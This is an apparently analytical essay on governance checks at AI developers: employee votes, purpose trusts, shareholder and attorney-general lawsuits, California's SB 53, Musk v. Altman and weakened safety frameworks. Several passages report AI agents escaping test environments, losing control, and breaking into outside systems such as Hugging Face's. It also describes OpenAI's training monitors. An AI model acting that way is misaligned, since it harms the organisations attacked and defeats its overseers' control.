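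A worker director sees the board's papers on every subject and can question managers before they act. But if worker directors hold only a third of the seats, they lose whenever the other directors agree, and confidentiality rules usually prevent them from telling other employees what they have learned. If all employees voted on a few listed matters instead, shareholders could not outvote them on those matters, but thousands of people would have to understand the question.

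An employee vote would be a poor way to decide whether to release a model. To judge whether a model was too good at hacking, employees would need the detailed test results, and if the company gave those to thousands of people, somebody would probably leak them. The vote would also have to take place within days. A vote on whether to drop a published promise would work much better, because employees can understand that decision without secret evidence and it can usually wait a month.

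Suppose Google had agreed in 2018 that it could abandon its promise on weapons only if a majority of its AI staff consented in a secret ballot. In 2025 its managers would have had to persuade them. The managers might have succeeded, since some employees favour military work and others would have worried about losing contracts. But the ballot would at least have shown what staff thought, unlike the signed letter at OpenAI in 2023.

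Employees should not have the power to remove a company's guardians, because they would also be voting on their own wealth.

### Voters who own no shares

The size of the conflict of interest depends heavily on how a company counts votes. The Collective Intelligence Project praises Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that gave its employees shares with ten votes each. If employees hold 15 percent of a company's shares on those terms and all other shares carry one vote each, employees cast 64 percent of the votes. This protects them from outside investors but gives the most power to the richest employees. An early engineer with 100,000 shares would outvote 99 support workers with 1,000 shares each, although the engineer has by far the most to lose from a delay.

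One vote per person, as in Baldwin's bill, would reduce this problem. The Spanish government's committee would go further and have companies identify everyone whose labour contributes to their products, including the people who label data for AI models, often in poorer countries. The aim is to eventually give them representation too. Most of these workers own no shares in the developer, so a fall in its share price would not directly cost them money. But they depend on its orders, and they could lose their work if there were a long delay. They also rarely see the results of safety tests.

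A company could instead require employee-elected directors to sell their shares. That would remove the directors' own conflict of interest, but the employees would still have one and could replace a director who cost them too much money.

### Which German findings carry over

In the study of German companies, giving workers a third of the board seats did not seem to reduce investment, so there is little reason to think that a few elected engineers would ruin an AI developer. But none of those companies had to raise money nearly as fast as OpenAI or Anthropic.

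Fauver and Fuerst expected employee directors to help most where work takes a lot of coordination, as training a frontier model does, so their findings may carry over best to AI developers. But a director who helps a company work more efficiently might speed up its releases as easily as improve its safety.

Shareholders in AI developers could also get around worker directors, as German shareholders have. Strine and colleagues describe how large shareholders in Germany deal with managers directly, or obtain information as lenders that the supervisory board never sees. Google and Amazon supply Anthropic, which gives them similar private channels to the company.

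The findings on pay and jobs are a weaker guide. German worker directors have works councils and strong unions behind them, while American AI employees mostly have neither. German worker directors also represent people who live mainly on their wages and can lose their jobs when a company takes a reckless risk. An AI engineer with several million dollars in shares has interests much closer to an investor's and may well vote like an investor on the timing of a release.

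## Who can step in when the guardians do not act?

Trustees, foundation directors and employees with votes can all fail to use their powers. A person harmed by an AI model may be able to sue the developer, but generally cannot sue its guardians for failing to prevent the harm. Courts hear a case against the guardians only from someone with standing, the legal right to bring it. Certain shareholders, the enforcers of a trust and state attorneys general have standing, and donors occasionally do.

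### Shareholders of a public benefit corporation

The Delaware Code lets shareholders sue directors who fail to balance profit, the interests of the people the company affects, and its public purpose. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2 percent.

At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion in March 2026, a 2 percent stake was worth about $17 billion, so very few holders besides the Foundation and Microsoft could have sued alone. If OpenAI lists its shares, a $2 million stake will be enough. That is already true at Anthropic because its shares are listed, and a wealthy individual or a medium-sized charity could now meet the threshold there.

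Winning would be much harder. Almost any decision satisfies the balancing duty if the directors are informed and have no conflict of interest, so the shareholders would usually have to show that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict. Suppose Anthropic's directors read a worrying safety report, conclude that a delay would only help less careful rivals, and release the model. A court would very probably let that decision stand. The shareholders would have a better case if the directors had never asked for the report.

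They would usually also need to have owned shares when the directors made the decision, and to explain why the board should not control the lawsuit, since the claim normally belongs to the company. The directors would seldom have to pay damages, because Delaware lets companies shield them from damages for carelessness and generally treats a failure to balance the three interests as no worse than carelessness. A successful lawsuit could more realistically lead to a court order that the directors reconsider their decision.

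Most shareholders also have little reason to sue over a release that makes them money. The MPower shareholders complained about the price of a deal and did not raise the company's purpose. An advocacy group that buys $2 million of shares is a more likely plaintiff.

### Enforcing a purpose trust

When Anthropic set up the LTBT, it gave the right to enforce the trust's terms to itself and to groups of large, long-standing shareholders. Neither is likely to sue trustees for doing too little. Anthropic's managers would have to ask a court for stricter oversight of themselves. Large shareholders have more reason to sue trustees whose caution costs them money than trustees who fail to act.

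Anyone who sued the trustees would have to show that they had broken the terms of the trust. Where those terms leave a matter to the trustees' judgment, courts usually intervene only if the trustees acted in bad faith or abused their discretion. The trustees left one of their board seats empty for months, but outsiders cannot tell whether that broke any duty because Anthropic has not published the trust agreement.

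A Delaware court can appoint another enforcer if the existing one is unwilling to act, but somebody has to bring the problem to the court. With a charitable trust, a state attorney general could do that. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a noncharitable purpose trust, so it probably has no public supervisor. Anthropic could instead name an independent enforcer with a budget, similar to the "Protector" of Patagonia's trust.

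### A donor tries: Musk v. Altman

Donors to a charity normally lose control of their money and cannot sue because they dislike what the charity does later. They may have a case if the gift created a trust for a particular purpose, as Elon Musk argued his donations to OpenAI had. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the money came without conditions, according to The Decoder (2026).

Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and of unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit they had no right to). He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars, Altman's removal from the board, and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

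On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to reject Musk's case against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that they never got past the first question on the verdict form because they found that he had sued too late. Musk filed the case on 5 August 2024, and according to The American Bazaar, OpenAI tried to prove that any harm had occurred more than three years before the filing for the first claim and more than two years before it for the second.

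The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that he might find it difficult to win (Fortune, 2026). Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and the timing of the harm is largely a question of fact.

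OpenAI therefore won the case without any court finding that it had kept to its charitable purpose. The case did not settle whether Musk's donations created a trust, whether the nonprofit's directors had neglected their duties, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at a charity's expense. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors also did not reach the claim against Microsoft or OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he tried to hire its staff for a rival business.

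The ground for the verdict matters to any donor who wants to act as an enforcer. OpenAI moved away from its original form in steps over many years. A donor who sues at the first step may have little harm to point to, but one who waits until the change is obvious may miss the deadline to sue.

### What an attorney general can do

State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. They can sue if a charity's directors neglect their duties or use its assets for something other than its purpose, and they do not need to own shares or have donated money to do so. A court can then block a transfer, order the return of assets, or remove directors. California was not a party to Musk's case, so the verdict against him does not bind the state, and its Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets.

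California and Delaware used this power to secure the agreement on OpenAI's restructuring without going to court. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta said the concessions ensured that OpenAI would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritize safety.

Critics have since asked him to reopen that agreement. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes a letter sent to him during the Musk trial, in which the coalition argued that the testimony had revealed new governance failures. Musk's lawsuit put evidence on the public record that an official with more time and wider powers could still use.

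The attorney general's authority over charities would not help much against Anthropic, because Anthropic is a business whose guardian is a private trust. A state has to rely instead on laws that apply to any company.

### California sues OpenAI

California used laws of that kind when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state had announced an investigation in September, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It demanded documents at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The defendants are OpenAI Group and the guardian that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation.

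The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds on its cover. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares. The cover does not cite charity law or the restructuring conditions, but these could still matter indirectly, because a practice that breaks another law can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

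The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be deceptive and destructive, removed their safeguards for experiments, and tested them in an environment they could escape from. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it strictly controlled its experiments. The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

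An OpenAI spokesperson said California's suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the Hugging Face hack.

California wants court orders to end the alleged practices and the nuisance, along with restitution and the surrender of any profits from the violations. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court counted a million customers misled by both defendants, it would be $5 billion. The orders probably matter more than the penalties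 because they could change how OpenAI tests its models.

Private groups can use the Unfair Competition Law too, but they must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under it. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. For example, it cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements may help prove that the companies knew about the risk, but they don't show that the four groups lost money or property.

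### When a safety promise becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, gives the state a simpler case to prove. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. As signed, it applies in full to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Only the attorney general can sue over a breach, for up to $1 million per violation.

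Suppose a developer promises in its framework to give outside testers two weeks with each new model, but gives them only three days. The state only has to show that the developer broke its promise, not that the model was dangerous or that anyone was harmed.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's internal framework. Fortune (2026) notes that SB 53 had by then made such commitments legally binding. But the group could only complain publicly and hope the attorney general would take up the case.

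The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain compared it in September with the company's older Preparedness Framework:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the critical risk level | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
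| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Models in use only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

The gap in the last row is serious because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. SB 53 does set a minimum by requiring every framework to address catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models. The state can also try to enforce broader promises by arguing that they were misleading statements to the public, as it does in part of its November case.

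In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI Report Card* says the company's proposals included shutdown controls and independent audits. An expert who spoke to Fortune (2026) suggested that safety may have been only part of its motive. Rules that every developer must follow would also make caution less of a competitive disadvantage for OpenAI. Even if OpenAI supports the rules for that selfish reason, audits would give the state technical evidence that it now has trouble getting.

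### Employees who report a danger

SB 53 also protects some of the people most likely to notice a broken promise. A frontier developer may not punish employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

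If the company dismisses her, she can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

The protection is narrower than the "right to warn" that OpenAI and DeepMind staff requested in 2024, and it doesn't cover going to a newspaper. A safety tester who saw logs of agents exchanging messages across supposedly isolated environments could qualify, but an engineer from another team who came across the same logs might not. The engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking but not reports of dangers that break no law.

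Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. This could help OpenAI's SSC, since its chair receives whatever the company's directors receive. Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so they would have to ask for the reports. Quarterly reports would have been too slow for the Hugging Face attack, where the break-in came about two weeks after the June warning. The staff who saw that warning also misjudged it, and a whistleblower law cannot prevent such errors.

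### Do internal checks need an outside enforcer?

OpenAI's restructuring is the best evidence that public officials can step in when guardians do not act. The OpenAI Foundation, the company's guardian, was ready to give up its power, and no investor or manager had a reason to object. Without the intervention of two attorneys general, the Foundation would probably not control the company today. At Ben & Jerry's, by contrast, no public official was responsible for protecting the directors, and the company's new owner removed them.

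In other cases, guardians have acted without a lawsuit. OpenAI's SSC obtained its two formal delays with no reported resistance. The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of a board, although private parties in Denmark generally cannot sue a foundation's directors. An outside enforcer matters most when the guardian and the company want the same thing. This is a particular danger at OpenAI, where nine people sit on both the guardian's board and the company's.

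The main objection is that public officials face pressures of their own. California and Delaware both elect their attorneys general, and the Pennsylvania official who blocked the Hershey sale was running for governor. When Bonta announced the OpenAI agreement, he also celebrated the company's commitment to stay in California. A state that values a company's presence may hesitate to drive it away. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made a stock market listing difficult.

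Congress could also limit the states' power to step in. In November 2025 it was considering a provision that would have overridden state laws on AI risks. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties opposed it (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). If such a provision passed, a developer might escape SB 53 without changing its own governance.

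Politics can also push officials to act, but probably on the most visible harms. At least eight other states had sued OpenAI by November, according to Boone, over claims that ChatGPT endangers children and gives adults harmful advice. Florida's suit, announced in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office), names Altman personally. A safety committee without staff is a much weaker campaign issue than an injured child or a spectacular hack, even if it leads to greater danger later.

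Limited expertise is harder to overcome. California learned of the 80 losses of control because OpenAI disclosed them, and the state's complaint says the company otherwise answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". OpenAI holds the logs and employs the people who can interpret them. The state is also slow. It sued four months after the attack, and in the meantime OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. No attorney general could review new models as fast as developers release them.

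Some of the most important questions can be answered without engineers, though. An official can ask whether OpenAI has published the annual report it promised, or how many people work for the SSC. A court could also use California's lawsuit to strengthen the SSC, the guardian OpenAI already has, by ordering the company to report every loss of control to it within days and to pay for independent staff who can read the logs. The judge would then not have to decide whether a particular model was safe.

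## Do AI developers with these checks behave differently from those without?

Courts and attorneys general can back up a guardian such as the SSC, but several large AI developers have no such body. Comparing these developers with OpenAI and Anthropic is the most direct way to look at whether guardians affect conduct, although there are very few companies to compare.

### Who is in charge where there is no guardian

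Mark Zuckerberg holds Meta shares that carry ten votes each, which give him roughly 60 percent of the votes, so he can choose the whole board. Elon Musk has similar control over SpaceX, which bought his AI company xAI in February 2026. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024.

Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes. DeepMind once sought a separate legal structure but did not get one, so its managers answer to Alphabet's. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, notes that it is unclear which body inside Google could halt a release against the executives' wishes.

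Two people who took part in OpenAI's 2023 crisis have since founded AI companies. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe system far more capable than people. It has disclosed little about its board. Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab is a public benefit corporation. According to press reports in 2025, her vote on its board outweighs all the other directors' votes combined, so they could not dismiss her as OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman.

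| Developer | Who chooses the board | Who outside management can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The SSC |
| Anthropic | The LTBT (four seats) and the founders (three) | The board; the LTBT in one special case |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, mainly Page and Brin | Alphabet's board |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board he elects |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | The board he elects |

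Founder control protects a company from investors at least as well as a guardian does. Shareholders could not remove Zuckerberg for holding back a model for a year, but nobody could overrule him if he released a model that his own safety staff thought dangerous. A guardian is therefore mostly useful as a check on the founder, and a fair comparison requires looking for cases where a guardian made managers act against their wishes.

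### The pledge to pause

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that such policies were meant to create urgency. A company that must stop at a certain point unless its safeguards are ready has a strong reason to prepare them.

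On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. The company argued that if one developer paused, the least careful developers would set the pace.

The commitments that remain depend largely on rivals. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay a very capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. The second commitment does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make that case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has not promised to.

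Williams and Freund, who analysed the changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* for the research centre GovAI, were at first rather negative about them but became more positive. They point out that a footnote in the old pledge let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same danger level without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic kept its existing protections and added regular Risk Reports, which set out how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead despite the risks.

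They worry most that without the pledge, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have credibly signaled danger, while a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release will not get the same reaction. They also think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, for example by requiring the board to approve any model above a certain capability level.

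Their account is fair to Anthropic, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes that guardians will resist competitive pressure. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for the change, and the trust did not prevent the change. The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Two of the four companies, counting Anthropic, have guardians.

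The frameworks became broader as well as weaker. Google extended its own to cover manipulation, models that work against their developers' intentions, and models used only inside the company. Meta added provisions on loss of control and described its risks in more detail. Companies with and without these checks were thus watching for more dangers while promising less about how they would respond.

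### What the guardians are known to have done

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them "in consultation with" the trust, so the trustees could have objected to the February change but not blocked it. Directors elected by the trust were not yet a majority of the board. No public record shows what the trustees advised.

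The trustees did gain some powers in the new policy. Since Anthropic (2026) revised it on 29 April, the trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. The company must also brief the trustees regularly. These changes make the trustees somewhat less dependent on managers for information. The trustees may well have suggested them, though Anthropic has not said so.

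Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report and tell the trust afterwards. The table's one special case applies when the decision to go ahead rests largely on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. The trust and the board must then both approve the report.

Suppose a new model would raise the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point in a world without similar models, but by only 0.1 points given what rivals have released. The executives need the trust's consent if they justify going ahead with the 0.1 figure, but not if they argue that the model's benefits outweigh the full 1-point risk. The rule sensibly covers the argument most likely to weaken a conscientious company's caution over time. However, the executives draft the Risk Reports, so they have a large say in which argument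 each report relies on. The reports appear every three to six months rather than with each release, and the board could remove the rule after only consulting the trustees.

In July Anthropic also narrowed a check by its staff. It had promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all employees who have ordinary clearance, and now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. The company cited security, which is plausible for a growing firm with valuable secrets, but fewer people can now compare the public version with the original.

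OpenAI's SSC has a less clearly defined role in changing the rules. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's weaker May 2026 document for California and the European Union, the company's lawyers oversee updates and "present" the important ones to the committee "for oversight". That wording does not require the committee's approval, though the committee's unpublished contract with the company may.

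OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the older and stronger document, dates from April 2025. OpenAI had committed to reviewing it at least once a year and updating it before any model reached the "critical" level of danger. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that the company had not updated it for 17 months, so it did not reflect the new corporate structure. By then OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra critical for cybersecurity, and it was working out the safeguards for such a model while preparing to release Astra.

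Some of those safeguards were expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that now watch all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the monitored work. A company that cared only about speed would not have accepted that expense lightly, but OpenAI had just had a very public accident and had strong reasons to act with or without a governance check. Neither this August statement nor the September one in which OpenAI judged Astra safe to release mentions the SSC.

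According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. The SSC would depend on that team for much of its evidence, so the SSC's account would be useful.

### The Pentagon asks for fewer limits

In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 it demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that attack without a human decision.

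The government's response went beyond the contract. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

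OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It accepted lawful use in general but said the terms ruled out domestic mass surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. After protests, it added clearer language on surveillance, and Altman admitted the company should not have rushed the deal. xAI, which had no guardian, had already accepted the Pentagon's standard, according to press reports.

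The contract at stake in the refusal was worth at most $200 million, only about 1.2 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The supply-chain label could have cost much more, and nobody at Anthropic could have known in February how the courts or customers would respond. The refusal is therefore good evidence that the company will sometimes accept a serious commercial risk for a principle.

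The refusal is much weaker evidence about the trust. Dario Amodei announced and defended it, and no public account describes the trustees as involved. The trust may have helped indirectly, because investors who cannot elect most of the board are less able to remove the chief executive. But Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk could have refused with even less risk of dismissal.

Just as little is public about OpenAI's side of the dispute. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose whether the SSC reviewed the Pentagon contract. The answer would help show what OpenAI counts as a safety decision. If an agreement on military use of its models isn't one, the rule that only the mission matters in safety decisions covers less than most readers would assume.

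Anthropic's limits were narrower than the praise for its refusal suggested. The Future of Life Institute says reporters later pressed Amodei about the possible use of Claude in an American strike on Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He admitted that he did not know how the military had used the system, but said the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. If the chief executive did not know, the trustees probably did not either.

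Anthropic dropped its pause pledge three days before the Pentagon's deadline, and some coverage linked the two. But the policy that contained the pledge covers catastrophic risks from the models themselves, while the Pentagon dispute was about permitted uses. Anthropic cited its rivals as the reason for the change.

### Similar accidents

Anthropic and Meta have reportedly had similar incidents, so the Hugging Face attack may not mean that OpenAI was unusually careless. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and broken into real organisations' systems. Not For Private Gain reports that Meta's models have also gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems, but considers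 OpenAI's case the most serious of them.

None of the three checks (the trust, the SSC and Zuckerberg's control) prevented this kind of failure. That is not very surprising, because few people outside the teams involved could have judged the tests the three companies were running. Anthropic's search counts in its favour, but it would be a better argument for guardians if the trustees had asked for it, and nobody has reported that they did.

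### What the ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff gathered public evidence and survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. A company's overall score is the average of its six area grades, on a scale where 4.0 is an A. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades predate the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack.

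At first sight the order supports guardians, since the two companies that have them took the top two places. But one of the six areas is governance, and one of its four indicators asks whether a company's legal structure contains enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit. A company can gain marks there for having a guardian that has never done anything. A rough check is to average the published letter grades with and without the governance area:

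| Developer | Published score | Average of six letter grades | Without governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

Letter grades are rounded, so small differences here mean little. The order stays the same without the marks for structure, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't rank first because of them. But OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind nearly disappears. The companies without guardians also differ from each other far more than Google DeepMind differs from Anthropic. Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI has a guardian, so something else must explain the gap between them.

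The index also gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey, which xAI did not do this time, and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research nonprofit SaferAI (2025), took a narrower approach. It scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores do not simply reflect an impossible standard.

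These scores measure what companies promised in writing, not what they did. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Some criteria reward oversight on paper, such as a senior officer responsible for risk, a post that only Anthropic described in any detail. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies reserved the right to decide case by case whether to take important steps such as a pause, and often left it unclear who had the final say. A guardian can do little to enforce such a promise, because managers can nearly always argue that they have kept it.

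How companies treat internal critics is easier to observe than some of their other conduct. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, while Anthropic, which has one of these checks, rules out such agreements where they would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. But a check doesn't guarantee this protection, since OpenAI used similar non-disparagement terms until 2024, while its nonprofit had full control.

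### Founders choose both the structure and the conduct

Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were worried about safety, then set up the trust and wrote the first safety framework. If cautious founders tend to run careful companies and appoint guardians, Anthropic would score well even if its trustees had no effect. The research on Danish foundations had the same problem, but economists could compare hundreds of companies there. Only two AI developers have guardians, and a handful do not.

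Following one company over time removes some of this difficulty. In February 2026, Anthropic's trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, and the company dropped its pledge to pause. The Future of Life Institute lowered OpenAI's grade from C+ to C in the first edition published after the company's first winter under its new structure. Neither the dropped pledge nor the lower grade supports the case for these checks, but competition was intensifying at the same time, and both companies might have retreated further on safety without them.

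It is also harder to tell whether a company is being careful because of these checks or because of the government when a government may step in at any time. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its new model, Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. Anthropic's own process had allowed the release. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model.

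The evidence is fairly firm that having a guardian did not stop either company from weakening its promises when its rivals were doing the same. It cannot show that guardians make no difference, because a comparison of this kind may miss their most useful work. The two delays the SSC requested, for example, would hardly affect a yearly grade. Another round of ratings would be less informative than a single published case in which Anthropic's executives asked the trustees to accept a risk because rivals were already taking it, with the trustees' answer and their reasons.
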